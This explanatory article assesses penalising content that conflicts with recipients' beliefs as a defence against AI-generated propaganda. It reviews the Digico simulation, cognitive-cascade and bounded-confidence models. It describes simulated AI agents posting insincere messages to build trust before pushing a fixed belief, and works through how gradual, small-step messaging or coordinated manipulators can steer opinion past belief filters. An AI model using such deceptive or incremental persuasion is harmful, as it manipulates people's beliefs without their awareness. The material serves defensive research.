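# Penalising Content That Conflicts With Recipients' Beliefs as a Defence Against Persuasive AI

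## What it means to penalise content for conflicting with beliefs

Penalising content for conflicting with its recipients' beliefs is one possible defence against propaganda, including propaganda that AI systems write and distribute. A message gets less reach, belief or trust when it contradicts what its recipient already thinks. People already do this themselves. For example, a woman who thinks burglary is rising in her city scrolls past a post saying that it fell last year, and thinks slightly less of whoever wrote it. A social media company could apply the same penalty through the software that chooses which posts each user sees. The software would estimate her opinion from her past behaviour and place the post lower in her feed.

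The idea is somewhat urgent because AI systems can now change people's minds in experiments at least as well as non-expert humans can, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), although evidence from outside the laboratory is still limited. *The Digital Ecosystem of Beliefs* (Bossens, Feng and Ong, 2024) describes an artificial social network built to study AI propaganda, in which a stronger penalty for messages that violate the sender's own beliefs was associated with a fall in converts from 38% to 30% of the simulated humans. Penalising messages that contradict the recipient's beliefs is a different rule, and it can have the opposite effect on the same message.

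### Propaganda, prior belief and belief distance

Propaganda is organised communication meant to move an audience towards a chosen belief, whether or not its statements are true. It often uses misleading information, as Bossens and colleagues note, but a campaign can also use accurate statements that its staff select to suit their purpose, so it helps to leave falsehood out of the definition. The definition also leaves open whether the persuasion is fair. Bengio and colleagues distinguish manipulation, which works without the target's full awareness, from rational persuasion by honest argument, and report that researchers disagree about where to draw the line.

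A prior belief is what a recipient believes before receiving a message, and how strongly they believe it. The strength matters because someone who vaguely supposes that burglary is up will change their mind more easily than someone who believes it after two break-ins.

Belief distance is the gap between a message's position and its recipient's on some scale. Bossens and colleagues use whole numbers from 0 to 9, so a message at 2 is 5 away from a reader at 7. Real opinions rarely fit such a scale neatly, and anyone applying a penalty outside a simulation has to estimate both positions.

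### Whose beliefs, or what evidence?

The same subtraction with a different reference point gives a different penalty. A recipient-conflict penalty grows with the distance between the message and the recipient's prior belief, and an insincerity penalty grows with the distance between the message and what its sender believes. A falsehood penalty depends on the distance between the message and the evidence, regardless of what anyone believes.

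Suppose 0 means burglary has fallen steeply, 9 means it has risen steeply, and the city's records support a 2. The woman in the example has a belief at 7. A political campaign posts that burglaries doubled last year, which is a claim at 8. Its staff invented the figure; they have seen the records and privately believe the answer is 2. A police statistician, who also believes it is 2, posts that burglaries fell by a fifth.

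| Penalty | Point of comparison | False post: burglaries doubled (8) | True but unwelcome post: burglaries fell by a fifth (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient-conflict | The reader's belief (7) | Distance 1, small penalty | Distance 5, large penalty |
| Insincerity | The sender's own belief (2 for both senders) | Distance 6, large penalty | Distance 0, no penalty |
| Falsehood | The evidence (2) | Distance 6, large penalty | Distance 0, no penalty |

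For this reader the recipient-conflict penalty gets both posts wrong. For her neighbour, who thinks burglary is falling and stands at 2, it gets both right, because the invented figure is 6 away and the true one is 0 away. The posts are the same for both readers, so whether the rule protects people or works against them depends on whether their existing belief is accurate.

The insincerity and falsehood penalties agree in the table only because the campaign's staff know the truth. If a resident believes the invented figure and passes it on, the distance between message and sender drops to 0, so there is no insincerity penalty, but the falsehood penalty is unchanged. Conversely, a lobbyist who repeats the statistician's figure without believing it incurs an insincerity penalty even though the figure is true.

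### Exposure, belief and trust

A penalty can lower the chance that a message reaches the recipient, reduce the weight she gives its claim as she reads, or count against the source afterwards, so that the sender's next message starts at a disadvantage. Belief-based trust updating is when people raise or lower their trust in a source according to whether its reports fit what they already believe.

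Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argued that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others, some directed at the source of a message and some at its content. They described three cases in which a message contradicts something the hearer believes. If the source seems unreliable, the hearer rejects the message, as when a drunk in the street announces that there is a white elephant around the corner. If the source has authority and the belief is weak, the hearer corrects the belief, as when you took Gil to be in his early twenties and he tells you he is 29. The third case is harder because the hearer is confident in both the source and the belief. If you thought Gil was in his early twenties and Lucy, whom you trust, says he must be in his early thirties, you have to lower your confidence in either your own estimate or Lucy.

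Only one of these outcomes is a plain rejection. In the others, the conflict prompts the hearer to weigh the belief against the source, and the hearer can end up giving up the belief. Software that acts on exposure prevents this, since a reader who never sees a post cannot consider its argument or notice that a trusted friend wrote it. A penalty of a given size is therefore harsher when a feed applies it than when a reader does. A penalty on trust acts more slowly but affects a wider range of content. Once the woman trusts the police statistician less over burglary, she may also discount what the statistician posts about car theft, a subject on which she had no view.

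### Why prior beliefs look like a good filter

The case for the recipient-conflict penalty starts from the claim that people's ordinary beliefs are mostly sound. Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist and one of Sperber's co-authors, argued in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are harder to influence than most commentators suppose. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the vast majority of beliefs come from perception or simple testimony, such as a wife saying that she will be home tonight, and that these beliefs serve people well. He calls people's most basic defence against influence plausibility checking. For example, a man who is told that there is an elephant in his backyard has to draw on what he knows about elephants and backyards just to understand the sentence, so he easily notices that it conflicts with what he knows.

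Mercier also thinks the failures of this check are limited. If one person believes the Nile is 5,000 miles long and another says 3,000, the worst likely outcome is that the first person ignores the second estimate, not that he moves to 6,000. People usually give the other estimate some weight, and in experiments of this sort they move, on average, about a third of the way towards it. The natural human penalty is therefore a discount, and a defence that copied it would give conflicting content less weight, which is far from banning it.

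Checking content against existing beliefs also has the advantage of taking little effort. People can't compare every claim with everything they know. Sperber and colleagues argued that they don't need to, because understanding an utterance already brings a small set of relevant beliefs to mind, and they notice contradictions with that set as a by-product. Sperber and colleagues called this assessment "imperfect but cost-effective".

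Psychologists dispute whether people check a claim's plausibility before believing it. Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues taught volunteers invented facts about the Hopi language, such as "a Monishna is a star", and followed each with a signal that it was true or false. Volunteers who were busy with another task when the signal came tended to remember false statements as true. Gilbert concluded that people accept whatever they understand and reject it only with further effort, a view that philosophers call Spinozan. A philosophical paper, *Belief*, defends the same view and holds that people often believe a claim without checking whether it fits their earlier beliefs. If this is right, people check plausibility only after they have believed a claim, and a tired or distracted reader may never do so.

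Sperber and colleagues replied that the Hopi sentences were a poor test, since nothing of interest follows from learning that a Monishna is not a star. Vorms, Harris and colleagues (2022) then repeated the experiment in *Plausibility matters*, using statements that varied in plausibility. The bias towards truth did not hold for the implausible statements, which volunteers seemed to register as false from the start. This is good evidence that a quick check exists, but weaker evidence that it works on propaganda. A claim can be unwelcome without being implausible, as "Burglary fell by a fifth" is to the woman who thinks burglary is rising.

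Propaganda ought to be especially vulnerable to this kind of check, because propagandists usually want to change people's minds, which means their messages conflict to some degree with what recipients believe. Mercier told 80,000 Hours that good arguments and trust in the speaker can each get a message past plausibility checking. Advertisers and propagandists who use posters and television can make little use of either, because they have no time to argue at length and the audience suspects a conflict of interest. People are left to judge the message by whether it fits what they already think.

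Penalising insincerity or falsehood instead requires information that is hard to get. To penalise insincerity, one needs access to the sender's mind, and Sperber and colleagues review research showing that even trained people are bad at spotting lies from a speaker's behaviour, including when the speaker is three years old. To penalise falsehood, somebody has to decide what is true. Bengio and colleagues raise this difficulty about training AI models to be truthful, and it applies equally to a platform that ranks posts. Recipients, by contrast, always have access to their own beliefs. AI arguably strengthens the case for relying on those beliefs, since it weakens the cues by which readers judge a source. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, observes that fluent, confident AI prose reads as trustworthy whether or not it is. Since style no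 longer helps readers judge a message, they can check little besides its content.

Another argument for the recipient-conflict penalty is that it deters falsehood. *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* (Sperber, 2013) defends the view, which the philosopher Kourken Michaelian had questioned, that people mostly tell the truth because their listeners would catch them if they did not. Even if this is right about communication in general, it supports the penalty less than it seems to, because listeners who check claims against their own beliefs give speakers a reason to be accurate only when those beliefs are accurate. When the beliefs are mistaken, speakers have a reason to agree with them anyway.

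### Conversion, evasion and true messages

Whether the penalty is worth having depends on whether it reduces conversion (the number of people who end up with the belief the propagandist wanted), whether senders can get round it, and how it affects true messages.

The historical record on conversion is somewhat encouraging. In Reason's *People Are Less Gullible Than You Think*, Mercier gives the example of the attempt to turn American prisoners into communists during the Korean War. Of about 4,400 captives, 23 chose to go to China, and he thinks the number of sincere converts was probably zero, because those who stayed had collaborated with their captors and feared a court martial at home. The example counts against the idea that exhausted people believe anything. It is weaker evidence about the effect of belief distance, since the prisoners had every reason to distrust the source as well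 as the message. A researcher has to compare the same propaganda with and without a recipient-conflict penalty to isolate the penalty's effect.

Sperber and colleagues pointed out that a speaker who expects a coherence check can use it to get past the listener's resistance. In their example, adapted from the philosopher Paul Grice, Andy remarks that Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend. Barbara thinks he has one, but expects Andy to disagree if she says so. Instead, she says that Steve has been paying a lot of visits to New York lately. Andy readily accepts this, sees what it suggests, and moves towards the conclusion he would have resisted. Barbara is being honest, and good arguments normally work this way, but a propagandist can use the same technique. A rule that measures only the distance between a statement and a belief would not penalise the remark about New York. Mercier's point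 that propagandists have no time to argue applies to posters and broadcasts, but not to a chatbot, which can argue for as long as the user keeps talking to it.

Penalising content that conflicts with beliefs may do the most harm when the content is true. Mercier regards the rejection of accurate information as the main problem in today's information environment. He told 80,000 Hours that nearly all the people who refuse vaccines or believe an election was stolen have heard the correct account somewhere and rejected it. In the Reason article he adds that scientists and journalists struggle to persuade people of accurate but counterintuitive claims, because the public's first reaction is to resist them. Kubsch says that students who check content against a misconception accept errors that agree with it and resist the correction. On his account, a reader can do everything right and still end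 up with a false belief if nothing she knew gave her a reason to doubt it.

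## A simulated network where insincere messages were penalised

Bossens and colleagues ran the same propaganda through a simulated network, varying the strength of the penalty for insincere messages. They modelled the network, called the Digital Ecosystem of Beliefs (Digico), loosely on YouTube. Each agent posts messages on its own channel and changes its belief in response to messages from other channels.

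### How Digico works

The standard version has 30 agents, 10 representing AIs and 20 representing humans. An agent's belief, on the scale from 0 to 9, could stand for a position on a contentious issue or the rating of a product. Messages are numbers on the same scale, not text, so no agent can argue for its position or make it sound appealing. Every agent picks its messages with a small neural network, not a language model, and the AIs differ from the humans only in their settings.

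Those settings can let the AIs post more often than humans, adapt their messaging faster and start with more influence over recommendations. They can also keep the AIs' beliefs fixed while human beliefs change. In the propaganda experiments, the researchers fixed every AI's belief at 0 and measured the share of humans whose beliefs also ended up at 0.

Each step of the simulation has four parts:

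1. Every agent broadcasts a number, which its neural network chooses in response to the messages it has seen. The number doesn't have to match the agent's own belief.
2. Every agent sees four messages from other agents. A weighted lottery picks them, and the weights can favour senders who are influential, senders who are near the recipient in a simulated social space (standing for things like geography and class), and messages close to the recipient's belief.
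3. An agent may adopt the position in a message as its own belief. This is more likely if it trusts the sender, and if the position is near what it already believes.
4. Every sender gets a score, which is the number of agents who saw its message minus a penalty.

After 50 steps, the program adds up each agent's scores. An evolutionary algorithm then produces new messaging strategies by randomly varying the ones that scored best. Beliefs carry over from one generation to the next. The AIs and two groups of ten humans evolve separately, so each group can develop its own way of messaging.

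In Digico, trust is a number that sets how strongly one agent's messages affect another agent's belief. Bossens and colleagues tried four rules for updating it. Under the fixed rule, trust never changes. Under the random rule, it rises and falls by chance, and under the momentum rule, it tends to keep moving in the direction it last moved. Only the fourth rule, "Reward", connects trust to the penalty. Under this rule, an agent that sees a message from a higher-scoring sender increases its trust in that sender by the gap between their scores.

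### How often the propaganda worked

When the AIs had no advantages, 5% of the humans ended up at belief 0. When the AIs had every advantage, including a fixed belief of 0, 49% did. Nearly all of the increase came from the fixed belief, since AIs with that advantage alone converted 48%. Posting more, adapting faster and having more influence added only one percentage point, even though the full set of advantages raised the AIs' share of views from a third to as much as 84%.

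The 49% is an average over the four trust rules, and the results under each rule were very different:

| Trust rule (AIs with every advantage, belief fixed at 0) | Humans at belief 0 |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 72% |
| Momentum | 68% |
| Score-following | 35% |
| Random | 22% |

Humans in Digico were therefore most vulnerable when they kept trusting the same sources. Restricting how many channels could change an agent's belief made them more vulnerable. With the strictest restriction and fixed trust, conversion rose from 72% to 85%.

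The result was much more reassuring in a larger network. With 100 AIs and 200 humans, the AIs were still one-third of the population and got 79% of the views, but only 12% of the humans ended up at belief 0. In the same network without AI advantages, the figure was 10%, which is what an even spread over ten possible beliefs would produce, so a penalty could have removed two percentage points at most. Bossens and colleagues attribute the small difference to agents in the larger network having many more sources they found credible. Real social networks have far more than 300 members, but the researchers chose the smaller network as their standard because the number of accounts a person listens to may be closer to 30.

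These percentages count only humans at exactly 0, so a human who moves from 7 to 1 doesn't count as a convert despite having come most of the way to the propagandist's position. A defence could therefore lower the percentages by stopping people one step short of 0. This matters because, under the fixed trust rule, the beliefs of the remaining humans clustered close to 0.

### Whose beliefs the penalty protects

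The abstract of the paper describes "a penalty for content that violates agents' beliefs". A reader could easily take the agents in question to be the audience, in which case this would be a recipient-conflict penalty. The formula for the score rules that out:

score at each step = views − λ × |b − m|

Here *m* is the message an agent sends and *b* is that agent's belief. The vertical bars mean the size of the gap between them, and λ (lambda) sets the penalty per unit of that gap. The other agents enter the formula only as viewers, and their beliefs don't affect the penalty, so it is a penalty on insincerity. In the burglary example, the campaign staff would lose 6λ for their invented figure, whoever read it.

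Bossens and colleagues call λ "truthfulness", which could also mislead readers, because Digico contains no facts for a message to contradict. An AI that believes 0 and posts 0 counts as perfectly truthful and incurs no penalty, however extreme or harmful that position might be in the real world. The experiment therefore doesn't show what penalising falsehoods would do.

How much the penalty matters depends on how it compares with views. Thirty agents each see four messages per step, which makes 120 views, or an average of 4 per sender. Suppose that a sender gets this average and posts a number 3 away from its own belief:

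| λ | Penalty | Score with 4 views |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 3.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 30 | −26 |

At 0.1 the penalty hardly matters, since one extra view more than offsets it. At 10 it dominates the score. A sender can get at most 29 views in one step, one from every other agent, so a sender whose message is 3 away from its belief would score below zero even with all 29, which is worse than an honest sender with no views.

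### The effect on conversion

Bossens and colleagues ran the propaganda experiment with λ at each of these four values, applying the same λ to every agent, human or AI. Under the score-following trust rule, converts fell from 38% to 30% as λ rose, a drop of 8 percentage points, or about a fifth of the converts. Under the other three trust rules, λ had no effect. The abstract gives the drop as "up to 8%", which understates the relative change and leaves out the condition on trust.

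The fall is probably not just noise, because conversion in the standard runs with score-following trust was 35%, with a spread of only about 1.5 points over three random starts. But it is modest for a thousandfold increase in the penalty. Even at its best, under a heavy penalty on insincerity, trusting high scorers left 30% of humans converted, compared with 22% when humans changed whom they trusted at random. λ made no difference to the random rule.

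The null results under the other three rules are arguably more informative than the fall, because they show that in Digico the penalty worked only when recipients' trust followed the sender's score. Under those three rules, the penalty still lowered the scores of insincere senders, which affected which messaging strategies survived into the next generation. But it didn't change how much recipients trusted the sender, and it didn't change who saw a message, because the lottery that assigns views doesn't use the score. The situation is a little like a video platform that cuts the advertising income of insincere channels but keeps recommending them to an audience that trusts them as much as before.

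Pressure to be sincere didn't weaken the propaganda through evolution because the AIs in these experiments had a fixed belief of 0, which was also the propaganda message. Sending propaganda was therefore sincere for them, so any pressure towards sincerity encouraged them to send more of it.

### Did the humans detect deception?

Bossens and colleagues attribute the fall to the detection of deception. They say that agents under the score-following rule can observe whether a sender is truthful, and give more trust to senders who are both popular and truthful. They conclude that propaganda becomes less effective when people can detect deception in others, and recommend that social networks give users incentives to look for it.

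The first of two problems with this interpretation is that no agent in Digico detects insincerity. The program has access to every sender's belief, calculates the penalty without error, and builds the result into a score that recipients follow. The experiment shows what might happen if people had a perfect lie detector that took no effort to use, which neither real people nor platforms have. A platform has especially little evidence to judge sincerity by when an account belongs to an AI system, because it may be unclear what counts as a belief for such a system.

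The second problem is that, under the equations, an AI that holds belief 0 and sends 0 incurs no penalty at any value of λ. Its score is its number of views, just as it would be without the penalty. So the penalty can't have reduced trust in AIs that were openly pushing the target belief, and something else must explain why fewer humans adopted that belief.

The penalty may have hurt the AIs because they were sending deceptive messages, which is close to what the researchers had in mind. They note that agents sometimes try to win others over with messages they don't believe. An AI might post 6 for a while to build an audience among humans near 6, then use their trust to promote 0. A high λ heavily penalises the first stage. If the AIs often did this, "detecting deception" would be a fair description of why the penalty hurt them. Bossens and colleagues report that agents in Digico often send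 deceptive messages.

The other possibility involves no deception by the AIs. The penalty also applied to humans, so it changed how much they trusted each other. Suppose that the AIs get 80% of the views, or roughly 10 views per step for an AI and 1 for a human. Ben, a human, posts a number that is 2 away from his own belief. He sees one message from an AI that sincerely posts 0 and one from Ann, a human who sincerely posts 5.

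- With λ at 0.01, Ben scores 0.98, the AI scores 10 and Ann scores 1. Ben's trust in the AI rises by 9.02 and his trust in Ann by 0.02.
- With λ at 10, Ben scores −19, while the AI and Ann still score 10 and 1. His trust in the AI rises by 29 and his trust in Ann by 20.

With the weak penalty, popularity determines how much trust each source gains, and the AI gains about 450 times as much as Ann. With the strong penalty, it gains about one and a half times as much, so Ben listens to Ann as well. This makes him harder to convert, although neither the AI nor Ann has deceived anyone. If this is what happened, the penalty worked by making popularity matter less, and a platform could get the same benefit by hiding view counts or otherwise weakening the link between popularity and trust.

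Both explanations are inferences from the published equations, and the reported results don't distinguish between them. The second also requires humans like Ben to keep sending messages they don't believe, because if he were sincere he would score the same as Ann and his trust in her wouldn't rise. A researcher could test the explanations by applying the penalty to the AIs alone and then to the humans alone, or by forcing the AIs to send 0 at every step. If conversion still fell with λ when the AIs could send only 0, deception by the AIs couldn't be the reason. These tests would need little computing time, since most sets of 80 runs took Bossens and colleagues between 10 and 20 minutes.

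The score-following rule may also have a drawback. In runs where the AIs' beliefs were fixed at random positions instead of at 0, agents that used this rule split into separate cliques with different beliefs. Bossens and colleagues compare this to an epistemic bubble, in which people don't hear from a variety of sources, and say they would expect it when the insincerity penalty affects trust. They don't report whether a stronger penalty produced more cliques.

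### Penalties for contradicting the recipient

Digico does contain recipient-conflict penalties, but they are in other equations and the researchers didn't vary their strength. One is in the rule for changing beliefs, which comes from an earlier model of how fake news spreads. The further a message's position is from the recipient's belief, the less likely the recipient is to adopt that position. For example, a human whose belief is at 7 is more likely to move to 6 than to 0.

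The recipient-conflict penalty was in force throughout the propaganda experiments, including those in which 72% and 85% of humans adopted belief 0, so it didn't stop the propaganda. It may have slowed it down, but nobody can tell by how much without a run in which the penalty is switched off. This penalty is therefore untested, whereas the insincerity penalty has a dose-response test with a small positive result.

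The other one affects exposure. A setting called K_b controls how much belief distance lowers a message's chances in the lottery that decides which messages an agent sees. If K_b is zero, agents see messages regardless of whether they agree with them, and if it is large, they see mostly messages that match what they already believe. Bossens and colleagues list the values they tried for the equivalent setting for influence, from 0.2 to 5, but they don't give a value for K_b. The front page of their public code repository, *digico*, posted by bossdm, doesn't give one either, so anyone who wants the number would have to find it in the code files.

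The dispute about deception depends partly on the missing value of K_b. If K_b was well above zero, an AI could win views by posting numbers close to what humans already believed, and a penalty on insincerity would discourage this. If K_b was zero, agreeable numbers would have gained the AIs no extra views, so they would have had much less reason to deceive, and the explanation based on humans like Ben and Ann would become more likely.

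The paper comes closest to testing a strict recipient-conflict penalty when it restricts how many channels can change an agent's belief. The researchers set each agent's smallest probabilities of being swayed by the others to zero, for up to half of the population. Those probabilities fall as belief distance grows, so the channels that lost their influence were partly the ones that disagreed most with the recipient. They were also the ones that the recipient trusted least, and the experiment doesn't separate disagreement from low trust.

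The restriction helped the propaganda. Conversion rose by around 15 points under the fixed, momentum and score-following rules, and by less than one point under the random rule. A plausible reason is that the penalty falls on different messages as people convert. For a human at 7, a message of 0 is the most distant one possible. Once she has reached 1, the distant messages come from people who still hold moderate views, so she loses the messages that could move her back towards them. As in the burglary example, the penalty's effect depends on the recipient's starting point, but here the propaganda itself moves that point.

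A similar restriction on which channels an agent could see raised the AIs' share of views by only one or two points. The AIs already had most of the views by then, so they had little left to gain.

### What the researchers advise platforms to do

Bossens and colleagues recommend that governments or platforms limit how many videos a channel can post, stop people from running multiple accounts, and keep recommendations fair enough that a variety of sources get a good share of the views. They urge individuals to consider many channels' opinions and learn to recognise deception. They also suggest that platforms adopt fact-checking tools such as X's Community Notes and use recommendation algorithms that encourage diverse beliefs.

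The results support some of this advice much better than the rest, with the strongest support for variety. Conversion was lowest when humans kept changing whom they trusted or had hundreds of agents to learn from. Using a recipient-conflict penalty in a feed would work against variety, because an algorithm that encourages diverse beliefs has to show people some content they disagree with.

Limits on posting have weaker support as a defence against propaganda. They would reduce the AIs' share of views, as would giving influence less weight in recommendations (the AIs got 95% of views when it had the most weight and 60% when it had the least). But the AIs converted almost as many humans without these advantages as with them. Limits on multiple accounts might do more. The propaganda was effective because a third of the network held the same unchanging belief, and one propagandist with ten accounts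 could bring that about. However, Bossens and colleagues didn't vary the proportion of AIs to test its effect.

Support for fact-checking is indirect at best, since it relies on a falsehood penalty and Digico doesn't include one.

### How far the results apply to real networks

Bossens and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the model matches the behaviour of real users, and that it should serve as a way to investigate plausible mechanisms, not as conclusive evidence. They also acknowledge that they greatly simplified the messages and beliefs and tested only static measures. They would like to add a "control agent" that responds to propaganda as it happens, for instance by steering the population towards beliefs that fit the evidence.

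Digico also doesn't model persuasive skill. Its AIs are stubborn, prolific and well placed, but a 0 from an AI is the same message as a 0 from a human. Current AI systems cause concern largely because they argue well and can adapt to the person they are talking to, and Digico can't show whether any penalty would work against those abilities.

The researchers suggest later versions could use language models as agents, which would allow real text and more complicated beliefs. Other groups have since built such networks. USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) describes a simulation in which language-model agents amplified each other's posts and pushed shared narratives without human control. Luca Luceri, the lead scientist, said this threat was already technically possible. His team's work supports Digico's assumption that a group of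 AIs could push one position together, but it doesn't build on Digico or repeat its test of the penalty.

Language models can realistically play the propagandists in a simulation because the real propagandists would also be language models. Using them to play the human audience is harder to justify. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) reports an attempt to reproduce an existing study of how people's political beliefs change, using language models in place of the participants. The models behaved in systematically different ways from the humans. If language models played the human roles in Digico, the messages would be more realistic, but the conversion rates could still be wrong. Such an error would especially affect a penalty that depends on how recipients react to disagreement.

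## How gradual messages get past a belief filter

As in Digico, when a recipient accepts a message, their beliefs shift, and a recipient-conflict penalty compares the next message with those new beliefs. A patient propagandist can therefore send a series of messages that each go slightly further than the last, without any of them being far from what the recipient believes at the time.

Rabb, Cowen and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive cascades*, simulated a campaign of this kind and compared it with less gradual ones. Their rule for changing beliefs is the same type as Digico's.

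### The cognitive cascade model

The model has 500 agents representing the public and one institution representing a media company. Every agent has a belief about a single proposition, such as "COVID is a hoax", on a scale from 0 (strong disbelief) through 3 (uncertainty) to 6 (strong belief). Each agent's starting belief is random, with every value equally likely.

At each of 100 time steps, the institution sends one message, a number on the same scale. Only its subscribers, the agents who start at 6, receive the message directly. An agent who believes it adopts its number as their own belief and passes it to all their neighbours in the network, who may do the same. An agent who doesn't believe it passes nothing on, so one agent's disbelief also reduces other agents' exposure.

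The chance that an agent believes a message depends on the belief distance, *d*:

chance of believing = 1 / (1 + e^(4(d − 2)))

The 2 is the distance at which the agent is equally likely to accept or reject the message, and the 4 controls how steeply the chance of acceptance falls around that point.

| Belief distance | Chance of believing the message |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.97% |
| 1 | 98.2% |
| 2 | 50% |
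| 3 | 1.8% |
| 4 | 0.03% |

Rabb and colleagues chose this curve after trying several others. They wanted agents to behave like people whose beliefs are part of their identity, who tend to dismiss evidence that conflicts too sharply with what they think. With gentler curves, some or all of the agents at 6 switched to 0 when the institution told them to, so the researchers chose a "stubborn" version in which none did. The model therefore assumes that agents resist abrupt messages, and the simulations are useful for finding out which campaigns can overcome that resistance.

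### Blunt and gradual campaigns

The institution followed one of three plans:

- In the single plan, it sent 6 throughout.
- In the split plan, it sent 6 for the first 50 steps and 0 for the rest.
- In the gradual plan, it started at 6, came down by one point every ten steps, and kept sending 0 once it got there.

On a network with random connections, the single plan moved agents at 4 and 5, and a few at 3, to 6. The split plan did the same in its first half, but no agents moved after it switched to 0. The gradual plan brought all the agents to 0, including those who had started at the top of the scale.

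The split plan failed partly because the institution's subscribers were all at 6, which made them the least likely to accept a message of 0. The message could reach other agents only through these subscribers, so agents at 1 or 2, who would have accepted it readily, never received it. A real media company that reversed its position might attract new subscribers, which the model doesn't allow.

Rabb and colleagues repeated the experiment on three other networks and got similar results on all of them. One had the short chains of acquaintance typical of real social networks, another had a few agents with very many connections, and in the third, agents connected mostly to others with similar beliefs. Having like-minded neighbours didn't protect agents from the gradual plan, although cascades were smaller in extra runs where these agents also had few connections.

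The researchers also ran the three plans under a rule that ignores belief distance and gives every exposure a 15% chance of converting the agent. Under that rule, the single plan took everyone to 6, and the split plan took everyone to 6 and then to 0. Comparing these results with the earlier ones roughly isolates the effect of a recipient-conflict penalty, although the rules also differ in how easily agents accept messages they nearly agree with. The penalty protected most of the population from a blunt campaign but nobody from a gradual one.

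### The arithmetic of small steps

An agent at 6 who receives a single message of 0 believes it about once in nine million tries. If the propagandist covers the same distance in six messages of one point each, the chance that the agent believes all six is 0.982^6, or about 90%.

| Route from 6 to 0 | Chance of believing each message | Chance of believing all of them |
|---|---|---|
| One message, 6 points away | 1 in 8.9 million | 1 in 8.9 million |
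| Two messages, 3 points apart | 1.8% | 1 in 3,100 |
| Three messages, 2 points apart | 50% | 12.5% |
| Six messages, 1 point apart | 98.2% | 90% |

These figures assume the agent sees each message once. An agent that isn't persuaded by one message can still catch up, because the next message is then two points away and has an even chance of persuading it. Allowing for this raises the chance of ending at 0 to about 94%. In the simulation, the institution also repeated each message for ten steps, which makes failure very unlikely.

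Small steps work so well because the penalty is mild at short distances and severe at long ones. If each extra point of distance halved the chance of belief instead, a message six points away would have a 1 in 64 chance of being believed. Six one-point messages in a row would have the same chance of all being believed, so the propagandist would gain nothing by going slowly. But repetition would restore the advantage of small steps. If the propagandist could send 60 messages, ten tries at each of six small steps would succeed about 99% of the time, against 61% for sixty tries at the full distance. This halving rule would also make people reject half of all mildly surprising news on first hearing it.

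The other assumption is that agents don't remember where they started. An agent whose belief has fallen from 6 to 3 reacts to a message of 2 exactly as if she had always been uncertain. A real person might recall that she was sure a month ago and wonder what changed her mind.

### When a stronger signal converts fewer people

The campaigns in the cognitive cascade model also face no opposition, since there is only one institution and agents only relay its messages. In bounded-confidence models, people also influence each other. Opinions are usually numbers from 0 to 1. At each step, everyone moves to the average of the opinions within a set distance, ε (epsilon), of their own, including their own, and ignores the rest. This distance is normally fixed, although some models let it adapt to surprise. McCroskey's *Latitude of Acceptance and the Semantic Differential* describes a similar concept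 from psychology, a person's latitude of acceptance, which is the range of positions they find acceptable. Their latitude of rejection is the range they find objectionable.

Hegselmann (2014), in *Bounded Confidence, Radical Groups, and Charismatic Leaders*, added radicals, propagandists who never change their position, to the bounded-confidence model. He gave 50 ordinary agents evenly spaced opinions, put between 1 and 50 radicals at 0.9, and varied ε from 0.01 to 0.5. For some values of ε, adding radicals reduced the number of ordinary agents who ended up at 0.9. For others, a few radicals converted nobody, a larger group suddenly converted everybody, and a still larger group converted fewer. The same results apply to a charismatic leader, because one person with ten times the usual influence has the same effect as ten radicals.

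Extra radicals can backfire. Suppose ε is 0.2, the radicals are at 0.9, Carla is at 0.75 and Dev is at 0.56. The radicals are close enough to influence Carla, but only Carla is close enough to influence Dev.

- With one radical, Carla moves to 0.737 in the first step, since Dev pulls her down slightly more than the radical pulls her up. Dev moves to 0.655. They remain close enough to influence each other, and after three steps Dev has reached 0.730 and can hear the radical himself. Both end up at 0.9.
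- With ten radicals, Carla jumps to 0.859 in the first step, while Dev moves to 0.655 as before. The gap between them is now just over 0.2, so Dev stops listening to Carla and stays at 0.655 permanently.

The ten radicals lose Dev because they convert his only link to them too quickly. Hegselmann cautioned that he had run each combination of settings only once, and that the even spacing of opinions might hide important effects. He and Ulrich Krause developed the approach in *Opinion dynamics under the influence of radical groups, charismatic leaders* (2015), which uses a single model for radical groups, leaders and other constant signals.

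How extreme the signal is also matters. In *Social Influence of Competing Groups and Leaders in Opinion Dynamics*, Glass and Glass (2020) modelled stubborn groups competing for the same population and found many cases in which the most successful group was intermediate in both size and extremeness. Small changes in the model's settings could also switch the whole population from one group to the other. Removing some of a campaign's accounts could therefore, in principle, help the remaining ones, though an effect this sensitive shouldn't be relied on in a real network.

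### Steering a population by moving the signal

A propagandist can avoid losing people like Dev by starting near them and moving slowly. *Opinion Dynamics with Manipulative Agents* (2025) gives a limit on how fast manipulators can shift their stated opinions without losing their followers. Suppose N followers share an opinion and K manipulators stay ε ahead of them, the furthest they can be without being ignored. At the next step the followers move to the average of all N + K opinions, which is Kε/(K + N) further along. The manipulators can then advance by the same amount.

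With 100 followers, 10 manipulators and an ε of 0.2, the group's opinion moves about 0.018 per step, so the manipulators need 28 steps to move it from 0.7 to 0.2. With 15 manipulators, they need 20. Extra manipulators speed up this kind of campaign without backfiring, because they always stay within ε of the group's opinion.

A single manipulator can move many voters by planning ahead. In *Optimal Opinion Control*, Hegselmann, König and colleagues (2014) studied 11 voters with opinions spaced evenly from 0 to 1 and an ε of 0.15. The manipulator could state any opinion at each step and wanted as many voters as possible between 0.375 and 0.625 by a chosen step. Three voters started in that range. With the best plans the researchers found, six were there after five steps and all 11 after ten. They also proved that one manipulator can eventually bring every voter into the target range if no opinion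 is too near either end of the scale.

But good fast plans were very hard to find. Random search almost never produced one, and the researchers couldn't establish the best result for campaigns of seven, eight or nine steps. One plan that appeared to convince ten voters convinced only four when the researchers recalculated it without rounding errors. Real propagandists know people's opinions much less precisely than that, so they would probably have to rely on slower methods that tolerate mistakes. How much influence they have also matters. In *Kinetic description of optimal control problems and applications to opinion consensus* (2014), weak control left a simulated population of 200 agents in three clusters, while strong control gathered it around the chosen opinion.

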